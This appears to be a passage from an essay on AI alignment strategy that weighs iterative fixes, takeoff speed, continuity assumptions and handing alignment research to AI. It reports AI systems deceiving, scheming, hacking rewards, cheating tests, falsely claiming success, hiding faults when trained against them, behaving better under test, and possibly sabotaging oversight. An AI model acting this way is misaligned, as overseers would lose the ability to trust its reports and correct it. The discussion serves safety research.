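One reader answered that society already copes with such problems because companies that hide their faults eventually lose customers, governments that hide theirs lose voters, and the people involved move to healthier organisations. This explains well why bad incentives usually stay within limits, but it depends on someone noticing the failure and having somewhere else to go. Neither may be true if a few AI systems do most of the world's work.

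### How much would removing the sudden jump help?

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* illustrates the disagreement with an imaginary AI called Yunna, who is about as capable as a thousand fast, very clever people. Her developers can read her thoughts, interpretability specialists study her mind, and her training rewards her for reporting problems and accepting shutdown. The goal is to make her fully *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct her or turn her off. The question is whether very careful developers could achieve this by trial and error.

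The essay combines Wentworth's five failures into three and gives rough, deliberately high estimates of the chance that each causes disaster, with 25% for sudden jumps, 50% for deception and problem-hiding, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for or measure. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The essay presents this as thinking out loud and calls the strategy reckless, but it rejects Wentworth's view that success is practically impossible.

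These estimates also show how little speed might matter. Eliminating the risk of a sudden jump would raise the chance of success only from 11% to 15%, while halving the risk from confusion, from 70% to 35%, would raise it to 24%. This understates the value of slow progress if extra time also helps researchers detect deception or clarify what they want. But they would get that benefit only by finding better methods, not by repeating the old ones more often.

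Wentworth replied that training can reward Yunna for *saying* that she searches her own mind for problems, but can't directly reward the search itself, and that faking the search may well be easier. He also doubted that people can measure something hidden by watching something visible, because they often misunderstand how the two are related. In his view, many fields make progress only because enough customers can recognise a bad product, and people in fields without such feedback mostly stagnate or fake their progress.

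The essay answers that imperfect evidence is still evidence. A teacher can't directly see whether a pupil understands, but can set harder questions, leave the room and check for cheating. This argument seems right if the pupil isn't trying to deceive the teacher, but it is much less convincing if the pupil is cleverer than the teacher and knows when they are being tested.

### Is it a yes-or-no question?

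Another critic objected to Wentworth's original division of the future into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails, arguing that how well it works is a matter of degree. On this view, people survive if it works well enough, and a technique such as RLHF can move them closer to that point even if it hides some problems.

Wentworth answered that companies already do a lot of trial and error without help from alignment researchers. Customers complain, testers find bugs, and engineers fix the problems. He argued that more trial and error from researchers would matter only if the companies' own efforts fell just short, which he thought very unlikely.

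Suppose commercial work supplies 20 useful corrections and alignment researchers add 5. The extra 5 change the outcome only if the problem takes between 21 and 25 corrections to solve. If every number from 1 to 50 is equally likely, the chance of this is 10%. If the range extends to 200, the chance falls to 2.5%. The critic replied that even if near misses made up only 5% of possible worlds, extra work might still do the most good in those worlds.

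The critic is right about the logic, and even a 2.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe would be worth a lot. Wentworth's argument is strongest for faults that customers notice, like GPT-4o's flattery, because companies have a commercial reason to fix them. It isn't a reason to neglect faults that customers miss, and Wentworth wouldn't want it used that way.

*all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* takes the objection further by arguing that people can change whether trial and error works. They can make lessons from weaker systems more likely to hold on stronger ones, or narrow the gap between the two. The essay accepts that every technical plan, theoretical or experimental, has to be developed without direct feedback from superhuman AI. It therefore recommends making each step as small as possible, which it says would largely require less political and economic competition.

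### Letting each generation align the next

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposes a sequence of small steps in which nobody ever has to align an AI much smarter than the supervisor:

1. Developers train AI agents on machine-learning research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, while people can still check that the agents follow instructions.
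2. They ask those agents to build a system that can be trusted with 24-month tasks.
3. The 24-month system builds one that people can trust with other kinds of work, such as diplomacy, and the process continues.

The second step works only if building a trustworthy 24-month system is a 12-month task. The weaker agents also need a way to judge the stronger one. Many of them could work together to grade a single piece of its work, or they could test it on questions whose answers they know but withhold from it, such as forecasts of historical events.

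One objection is that this hides one huge step inside many small ones. The essay's answer is that the supervisors improve too. As AIs do work that is harder to evaluate, they also put more effort into evaluating it, so the gap between supervisor and system need not grow.

A commenter was unconvinced, noting that if alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and a 49% chance of surviving 35. The sequence also has to start with an AI that is aligned, not just one that isn't dangerous yet. The commenter also expected different problems at different levels of ability. For example, a supervisor that has learned not to invent facts may be no better at detecting flattery.

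The 98% calculation assumes that nobody repairs a fault inherited from an earlier generation. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more hopeful possibility, in which AIs that are corrigible enough help people make their successors more corrigible. The AIs would also have to be competent and wise enough to avoid terrible decisions and to pass on those qualities.

Suppose, as a simple model, that each generation adds 1 point of new misalignment and multiplies the misalignment it inherited by a fixed factor. If it halves what it inherited, the total never exceeds 2 points. If it passes everything on unchanged, the total reaches 10 points after ten generations. If it makes inherited faults 20% worse, the total reaches 26 points over the same period and grows faster each generation. Small steps help only if supervisors remove faults at least about as quickly as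 they introduce and amplify them, and nobody has measured these rates for alignment.

### Experiments with small steps

Experiments on ordinary tasks give mixed results. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that training through models of intermediate size could work better than having a weak teacher train a strong student directly.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, got a similar result after filtering out unreliable labels. They trained a small network to predict, from a teacher model's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's labels was correct. They then trained the student only on the labels that the network rated most likely to be correct. In one case, a teacher with one billion parameters scored 43.1% on general-knowledge questions, and a student with 13 billion scored 73.8% before training. Training on the teacher's unfiltered labels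 raised the student's score to 74.7%, compared with 80.9% for filtered labels and 81.2% for correct labels.

When each trained student became the teacher of the next, the gains accumulated, and the chain beat direct training as the students got larger. The filter worked on new questions of the same type but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. A developer therefore couldn't assume that a filter built on easy tasks would be reliable on unfamiliar work.

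*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the opposite with another method, in which the student learns from a teacher's guidance on answers the student wrote. A 7-billion-parameter model trained directly from a half-billion-parameter teacher scored 72.7%. Training through chains of intermediate models gave scores between 70.0% and 71.3%, and longer chains scored slightly lower. One explanation is that each model in the chain passes on only part of what the original teacher could offer.

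So small steps can preserve or lose information, and which happens seems to depend on the method. These experiments measured accuracy on tasks with known answers, and no student was trying to deceive its teacher, so they provide little evidence about whether honesty or corrigibility would survive such a chain. In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, one side did try to deceive the other, and extra steps helped only when the supervisor started with an advantage.

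### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Testing a fix on gradually stronger systems is possible only if AI capabilities don't jump suddenly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes this an explicit assumption of Google DeepMind's safety plan. The paper calls it *approximate continuity*, which means that general abilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. The assumption doesn't cover calendar time, so a fast takeoff driven by AI systems doing research could still satisfy it.

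This lets them prepare for the abilities they can foresee over the next several increases in scale, without having to protect against arbitrarily powerful AI. They can accept some surprises, as long as these meet three conditions:

- They are not too large. A model doesn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one jump.
- They are not too frequent, so developers can afford to deal with each one.
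- They are not too general. A jump in one narrow ability is less dangerous because other weaknesses still hold the model back.

Shah and colleagues note that large jumps are rare in the history of technologies that many people were working to improve. They also report that scores on broad AI benchmarks have been fairly predictable, with errors of up to 20 percentage points when researchers extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on individual tasks are less predictable, but the reported jumps rarely exceed 50 points. In the few cases where a model went from chance to above 90%, computing power had increased roughly tenfold or more, so smaller increases might have shown a smoother rise.

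Some jumps also come from how researchers measure success. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its accuracy on each step from 70% to 95% raises its success rate from about 3% to 60%. Measuring single steps makes the trend look smoother, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a smoother trend may not help much, because users and attackers care whether the whole task succeeds. A new technique discovered outside the company could also suddenly improve a model already in use.

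There is fairly good evidence that general ability increases continuously, but that isn't enough for safety, because a small rise in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. In the earlier audit example, honest work succeeded 60% of the time, so cheating becomes the better strategy if the model's chance of disabling the audit rises from 55% to 65%.

Smooth progress can also wear down a safety margin. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as a gap between AI capability and people's capacity to control it, measured on the same scale, that grows whenever capability rises faster than control. Suppose current safeguards can handle a system 12 points more capable than today's best, capability rises by 14 points a year, and safeguards improve by 10. The margin disappears in three years without any sudden jump in capability. The paper notes that a growing gap doesn't by itself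 prove that control is inadequate, because that depends on the initial margin and how long the trend continues.

### Signs that a step was too large

Developers can best find out whether a fix carries over to a stronger model by making predictions and checking them. Before training a new model, they could write down how often they expect it to show each known fault if they apply the current fixes unchanged. They would then test the model in isolation, before giving it wide access. If they predicted a fault in 0.1% of runs and found it in 2%, the fix didn't carry over, even though 2% might sound low.

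Shlegeris pointed to two surprising discoveries. In emergent misalignment, training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. He said he would change his mind and expect more such surprises if something equally strange appeared with every tenfold increase in effective computing power, and researchers couldn't find it in weaker models even when they went back to look. He didn't think this had happened much so far. Yudkowsky replied that what people could have found in weaker models doesn't matter if they didn't look.

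| What to compare between models | Sign that the step was too large |
|---|---|
| Predicted and actual abilities | Many tasks go from near-zero success to reliable success at once |
| Predicted and actual rates of known faults | Old fixes work much less well on the new model |
| New faults | Researchers can't reproduce them in weaker models, even after searching |
| The older model's reviews and slow expert reviews | The older model misses many faults in the new model's work that the experts find |
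| Behaviour in tests and in real use | The new model behaves much better when it recognises a test |

At least one recent step was too large by the fourth measure, since a newer Anthropic model exploited loopholes in training tasks that older ones had missed. The mistake was survivable and Anthropic learned from it, as supporters of small steps would hope. But the evidence about known faults is less encouraging than it looked in 2025. That year, one participant in the discussion of *The Problem* said better techniques had reduced reward hacking even as models became more capable. A later reply said GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 seemed much more prone to reward hacking than their predecessors, and better at it.

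Developers can also test a fix under worse conditions than they expect. Shlegeris suggested making the reward signal artificially less intelligent and seeing whether the model starts to exploit it. This imitates a supervisor who has fallen behind. A fix that still works with a much weaker supervisor is more likely to work when the model next improves. He thought techniques that had worked well through slow scaling would be pretty likely to survive one more tenfold increase, provided that the researchers were thoughtful and the AIs weren't sabotaging the experiments.

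A record of successful steps can support only limited confidence. Under a standard rule for estimating probabilities from a short record, after n successes and no failures, the next step has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. Eight successes give 90%, and reaching 99% requires 98. The rule also assumes that the next step is like the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky disputes for the first critical try.

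## Choose the research that fits the pace and the capability level

Someone who has made all six estimates still has to decide what to work on. Three illustrative forecasts show how that decision changes with the pace of progress.

### Three forecasts

In each forecast, as before, the harm a single decision can do rises a hundredfold before becoming critical, and only the doubling time differs. The rise takes 6.6 years if the harm doubles every 12 months, 20 months if it doubles every three months, and a little over three months if it doubles every half month.

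To see which problem comes first, suppose an AI does work that is hard to check, and the errors its training signal misses destroy 1% of the remaining value every month. Suppose it also has a hidden fault that could cause a catastrophe. Each attempt to correct the fault takes a year and works half the time. If the fault is still there when possible harm becomes critical, it has a 20% chance of destroying everything. Developers have time to complete six attempts before then in the slowest forecast, one in the middle forecast and none in the fastest.

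| Possible harm per decision doubles every | One-month corrections | One-year corrections | Value lost to the wrong signal | Expected loss from the hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 80 | 7 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 3 months | 20 | 2 | 18% | 10% |
| Half a month | 3 | 0.3 | 3% | 20% |

The losses are invented, but they show why pace matters. A wrong training signal does damage gradually, so it does less in a fast takeoff, whereas a single bad decision may be enough to cause a catastrophe. On hard-to-check work, fixing the training signal therefore comes first in the slowest and middle forecasts, and avoiding catastrophe comes first in the fastest. On checkable work, the signal is nearly right and causes almost no loss, so avoiding catastrophe comes first at every pace. In the slowest forecast, though, the expected loss on checkable work is only 0.3%, so neither problem is pressing.

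Each answer depends on an assumption that could easily be wrong:

- **Doubling every 12 months.** This assumes that the AI starts with little access. If possible harm starts at half the critical level, only one year is left, and the two losses are about equal, at 11% and 10%. With any more access than that, catastrophe avoidance binds first.
- **Doubling every three months.** The answer depends on how costly the missed errors are. At 0.5% a month instead of 1%, the wrong signal costs about 10%, the same as the hidden fault.
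- **Doubling every half-month.** This assumes that the hidden fault takes a year to correct. If better detection cut that to a month, three attempts would fit, and the expected loss would fall from 20% to 2.5%, just below the cost of the wrong signal.
- **Checkable work at any pace.** This assumes that the check is sound. If a model can pass it without doing the task, the training signal may bind first after all.

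The slowest forecast also assumes that nobody improves the signal for 6.6 years. If researchers repaired it after two years, the loss would be 21% instead of 55%. A slow takeoff is therefore a good reason to work on the signal, because the research has time to help.

### What companies will fix without help

Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (April 2022) that takeoff speed also determines who will do the research. In a slow takeoff, AI is already a very big deal before it becomes dangerous, so many alignment problems appear first in ordinary products, and companies assign many people to them. Researchers who worry about extinction should try to anticipate the problems that companies will miss. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022, and the people already worried about it have to do most of the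 research themselves.

In a fast takeoff, a researcher can pick a technical problem and try to solve it, but choosing a project for a slow takeoff also requires predicting what will be obvious to whom, and when. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would use simple versions of several well-known proposals anyway, such as having current models help evaluate new ones. He was less sure that they would push these methods to their limits.

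His prediction has held up fairly well. Anthropic dealt with blackmail by its models using ordinary training data, and AI reviewers are now common. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using a full scalable oversight protocol, such as debate, in production. Shlegeris wanted researchers to look for this kind of gap.

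John Wentworth replied that companies will train their systems to conceal the visible problems. There is some evidence that training can do this. Joe Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* mentions an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's reward hacking but didn't remove it.

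If Wentworth is right, a slow takeoff leaves researchers with more to do than Shlegeris's argument suggests. A company has a commercial reason to train a model until a fault shows up less often in its measurements, but less reason to pay for a search for whatever that training hid. Outside researchers could concentrate on that search.

Another commenter thought that early technical work would be valuable even if everyone were certain of a slow takeoff. Even a long takeoff is too short if the necessary research takes a year longer. Good ideas also take time to spread, because every developer with enough computing power has to understand and apply them. Hiring more people near the end can't fully make up for a late start.

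### Handing the research to AI

The discussion so far assumes that people do the research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike argues that people don't have to align superintelligence themselves. They only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this much easier, because alignment researchers can read and understand work in their own field. He reasons that if people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too.

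At the start of 2025, people at Anthropic wrote most of their research code by hand. A year later, Claude wrote almost all of it, ran standard experiments mostly by itself, and did most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Models are weaker at research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Leike suggests letting them try a great many ideas, keeping the best results, and asking them to replicate the most interesting ones several times. On problems where progress can be scored, automated researchers have already found better methods than people did.

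Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work.

Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product") for AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A handoff happens when people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that this research is safe and good. A company could have an alignment MVP without a handoff, for instance by letting the AI do the research while people read it and step in when they find a problem.

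Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work over to AI once it can improve itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says in the article that humanity would otherwise get "left in the dust".

### Eight years of research in two months

In an online discussion, Greenblatt estimated how much research a handoff could produce. He imagined AIs that surpass top experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy, and that try hard to do the right thing even on tasks that are difficult to check. He guessed that a company could get about 3 million years of AI labour per year, with each AI working at 50 times human speed.

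That corresponds to 60,000 AIs running at once. If 20% of the labour goes to alignment, 12,000 AIs work on it, and in two months each does a little over eight years of work. Greenblatt rounds this to eight years of work by 10,000 top experts. Six months would give 25 years of work. He warns that the error bars are very wide.

He concluded that things would go wrong from there only if takeoff were very fast or alignment very difficult, though a shortage of computing power could also be a problem. Even in the fastest forecast above, each AI would have time to do almost 14 years of work during the hundredfold rise, so labour wouldn't be scarce.

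Experiments might limit how fast the research can go. Each AI would have little computing power for its own tests, although purely theoretical work needs hardly any. Some experiments also have to run one after another. If each test of a new training method takes a week, only eight fit into two months, however many AIs are waiting for the results.

Human attention would be scarcer still. If 1,000 experts spent the same two months only reviewing the alignment work, they would put in about 167 years of work against the AIs' 100,000, or one hour of review for every 600 hours of research. The estimate is therefore useful only if people can trust most of the work without reading it.

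Greenblatt's opponent in the discussion also doubted that AI would help safety research as much as capabilities research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this doubt seriously in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*: safety is harder to measure. If an AI hides its misbehaviour, for example, it is hard to tell whether safety is improving.

Redwood Research describes the effort needed to keep alignment in step with capabilities as a tax. If a company spends 20% of its AI labour on alignment and 80% on capabilities, the tax is 25%. Redwood thinks the necessary tax could be negligible or well over 100%. If alignment needed ten times as much effort as capabilities, the company would have to spend about 91% of its AI labour on alignment and would presumably lose any race against a company that didn't.

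### Why a fast takeoff can make the training signal more urgent

In the fastest forecast, catastrophe avoidance came first because a wrong signal could do damage for only three months. Handing research over to AIs can reverse that order. If AIs do research much faster than people can follow, people have to hand it over early or find a way to slow down. If they hand it over, the AIs have to do honest, competent work on open-ended tasks that nobody can check.

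If a faulty signal trained those AIs to produce work that merely looks good, they might approve an unsafe successor. The signal would then cause the catastrophe directly, without years of accumulated errors. If the chance of this is 25%, it exceeds the 20% expected loss from the hidden fault, so the training signal is the first problem to solve even in the fastest forecast.

Greenblatt thinks the overselling he saw in Claude models already harms safety research more than it harms capabilities research. The difference is modest for now, but he expects it to grow. He explains in Redwood Research's essay on current misalignment that companies will fix the parts of the problem that matter most to customers, leaving parts that matter a lot for safety research.

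Redwood Research favours handing off safety research and strategy when AIs are only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate them. Such AIs are less likely to scheme than stronger ones and easier for people to oversee. They would also be fast enough, perhaps working more than 30 times as fast as people, and could decide later whether to trust a stronger system.

Redwood Research expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to make the handoff safe before it happens, so a stronger AI would save little time, even though it might do the work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times. The fastest forecast allows only a few months in total, so anyone who takes it seriously should prepare for the handoff now.

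Redwood Research thinks that if the first AIs are good enough, they probably have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with only a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as a month. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition. The estimate excludes the chance that the first AIs are schemers or do careless work.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

A handoff could fail even if no AI is scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AIs gathers evidence that the next generation isn't scheming. People or AIs then combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which could be convincing but wrong.

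In their example, AIs produce ten papers, each of which is evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they lower the chance to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing, the chance of scheming is about 5%. That is fifty times as high, even though nobody made a mistake in any single paper.

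Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these hidden connections than human research, because the AIs share weights, data and training. They also expect its mistakes to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval doesn't remove the mistakes people miss. AIs also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

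Some errors are still easy to find. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues worry about what happens when tasks get harder to check and errors get subtler.

Scientists usually correct such errors eventually. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory showed otherwise. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime. But an alignment researcher who wrongly declares a powerful model safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

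A commenter on Leike's essay added that reviewers can't check an AI's judgement separately, because judgement affects the whole research process. Even an AI that is only writing code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention. This weakens Leike's suggestion that models replicate their most interesting results, since copies of one model may repeat the same misjudgement.

### Is the plan circular?

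The plan may seem circular because it uses aligned AI to solve alignment. Greenblatt's opponent made this objection, pointing out that Greenblatt assumes in his arithmetic that the AIs already try hard to do the right thing.

Greenblatt answered that he thought it was close to a toss-up whether AIs at that level would scheme without specific efforts to prevent it. If they don't scheme, he didn't think making them trustworthy enough looked especially hard, because people could try many times and measure much of what they want. He still thought total failure was quite plausible, and he would be sceptical of anyone who put the risk below 3%.

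Carlsmith's fuller answer starts from how people check different kinds of research. They can check some work just by seeing whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. They check what he calls normal science with experiments and mathematics, and they have a fairly good record of doing so. They can check conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, only by thinking and arguing about it, and experts often continue to disagree.

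Much of alignment research is normal science. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating that part first, then using a huge amount of the automated research to find better ways of judging conceptual work. He doesn't think this is circular, because people could in principle build an AI that does physics research without doing much physics themselves, and the same may be true of conceptual alignment research.

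He also describes experiments that these automated researchers could run. They could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce those results. They could also put subtle errors into philosophical arguments and measure whether oversight methods help people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which one AI hides errors in a collection of papers and reviewers try to find them with AI help.

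The disagreement is mostly about the safety assessment. Carlsmith admits that the assessment requires combining different kinds of evidence into a judgement of risk, which is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first automated researchers without major new theory. Bowkis and colleagues think shared errors do the most damage at this step, and that existing oversight methods can't yet handle them. The proposed experiments would help settle this, since they measure whether reviewers catch deliberately planted errors.

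Carlsmith also lists more ordinary ways to fail. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on, and a company might build a good automated researcher but give it too little time or computing power. He still thinks people have "a real shot". He thinks it would be unwise to count on any of the alternatives to automating the research, which are that the problem turns out to be easy, that progress is slow, that governments arrange a long pause, or that scientists learn to copy human brains into computers.

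### Whether anyone still reads the work

Leike's plan depends on people being able to read and understand an automated researcher's work. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of that work may overwhelm them long before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

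Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects. Programmers there were producing more code, but reviewers were writing fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since good code may need fewer of them. But if reviewers are commenting less because they are reading less, work that experts could easily check becomes hard to check in practice, and the training signal fails at a lower capability level than the work's difficulty would suggest.

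One proposal is *comprehension audits*. An independent auditor picks an important experiment or change, and the team responsible has to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it and on any release that depends on it stops until they can. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything.

Unlike many proposed limits, this one gives a company a definite stopping point. It also tends to slow automation when people fall behind, which is when extra time is most useful. Its weakness is that understanding research doesn't make it correct. Researchers could explain all ten papers in the earlier example perfectly and still share the papers' mistaken assumption.

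### Work that shouldn't wait for the handoff

Evan Hubinger strongly supports automating alignment research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he nevertheless gives four reasons for people to work on the hard parts now:

- Automation is gradual, so when the hard problems arrive, people will probably still be doing a lot of the research.
- People have to align the automated researcher first, and this may already require solutions to some of the hard problems.
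- People who haven't worked on a problem don't know exactly what they want an AI to do about it, and can't judge how well it is doing.
- The AI may need longer to find the answers than a race between companies allows.

The first reason is strongest if progress is slow. In a 2026 forecast, the researcher David Africa estimated the length of tasks AI could do on its own by April 2027. If that length doubled every seven months, AI could do tasks that take about two and a half days. If it doubled every 90 days, AI could do tasks that take 15 to 18 days, and by mid-2027 researchers would be managing mostly or entirely AIs. In his middle case, people could delegate open-ended experiments by then, but not a full research cycle.

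The last reason is strongest if progress is fast, so the case for starting now doesn't depend much on the forecast. The choice of work does. If there are years to go, people can leave experiments with clear scores to AI and concentrate on problems nobody can score yet. If they have only months, they need to make the first automated researchers honest, since there may be no time to correct them afterwards.

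### Matching the research to the capability level

The simplest research is on *behavioural fixes*, such as adding examples of good behaviour to the training data. These suit models whose faults people can see. Hubinger expects people to succeed if alignment requires only such fixes, and he thinks failing in that case would be especially embarrassing.

When models get better at hiding faults, researchers need practice on known faults. They can get it from deliberately misaligned test models, called *model organisms*. Because the researchers put the fault there, they can tell whether a method finds or removes it. Long training on real-world goals, such as running a business, rewards models for gathering money and influence, so Hubinger most wants test models like those such training might produce. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this kind of training at 20% to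 25%, and it remains his main worry.

Scalable oversight becomes the priority once reviewers start accepting bad work. Hubinger wants methods that keep working without correct answers from people, who won't have them for the hardest tasks.

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. A more capable model can pretend more convincingly in a test, but Hubinger sees no clear reason why it should get better at not thinking about the pretence. Interpretability might therefore show researchers whether a fix worked when they can no longer tell from the model's behaviour. This research is more urgent because the UK AI Security Institute found that written reasoning is becoming less informative.

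In the hardest case, which Hubinger calls *one-shotting alignment*, developers need a training process they are confident will produce an aligned model, even though they can't reliably check the result. He suspects the best evidence will come from trying the process on test models beforehand. Developers also need a science of generalisation, to predict what a given kind of training leads to, and a margin of safety in case some of the training pushes the model the wrong way.

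*Control* research makes it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage the work. Hubinger sees it as a second layer of defence that lets people keep using imperfect AIs longer. It deserves more of the effort in a fast takeoff, when there is little time to correct a hidden fault, and for any system that already has broad access.

The pace determines how early each kind of research has to start. If the five capability levels in the table below divide the hundredfold rise in possible harm evenly, each level lasts about 16 months in the slowest forecast, four months in the middle one, and about 20 days in the fastest. In the slowest forecast, researchers can shift their effort as one method begins to fail, but in the fastest, methods for all five levels have to be ready before the rise begins.

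Some warning signs apply at every capability level. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, and how many faults get past reviewers. They would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work, a combination that is a reason to slow the handoff to AI.

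Greenblatt describes several possible futures that call for different plans. In "Slopolis", AIs produce poor work that looks good, so the training signal is the main problem. In "Hackistan", AIs cheat blatantly, in ways that are often easy to discover afterwards but hard to prevent. In "Schemeria", people have caught AIs pursuing their own long-term goals. Redwood Research recommends that people who find clear scheming shift effort from behavioural tests to eliminating the scheming.

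A year with no detected scheming is consistent with both "Lurkville", where AIs scheme without getting caught, and "Easyland", where they don't scheme and the other problems are mild, so it isn't a good reason to cut research on scheming.

Greenblatt leaned towards Hackistan in early 2025 and towards Slopolis by April 2026. The Hugging Face attack three months later looks more like Hackistan, so it probably makes sense to prepare for a mixture of the two, as he does.

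The observation in each row of the table is a reason to move effort to the row below. The last row has nothing below it, so if its warning sign appears, developers should delay training the new model.

| Capability level | Research to put first | Observation that should change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the work and see its faults | Behavioural fixes | A fault returns in the next model, or disappears only when the model recognises a test |
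| Models start to hide faults but can't yet do irreversible harm | Deliberately misaligned test models | Methods that work on the test models fail on faults that arose by themselves |
| Quick reviewers accept bad work that careful experts would reject | Scalable oversight | On problems with known answers, people with AI help do no better than people without it |
| Good behaviour is no longer good evidence of good motives | Interpretability | The tools miss faults that researchers planted |
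| Even careful experts can't judge the work, and one failure could be irreversible | One-shotting alignment | Test models turn out differently from what researchers predicted |
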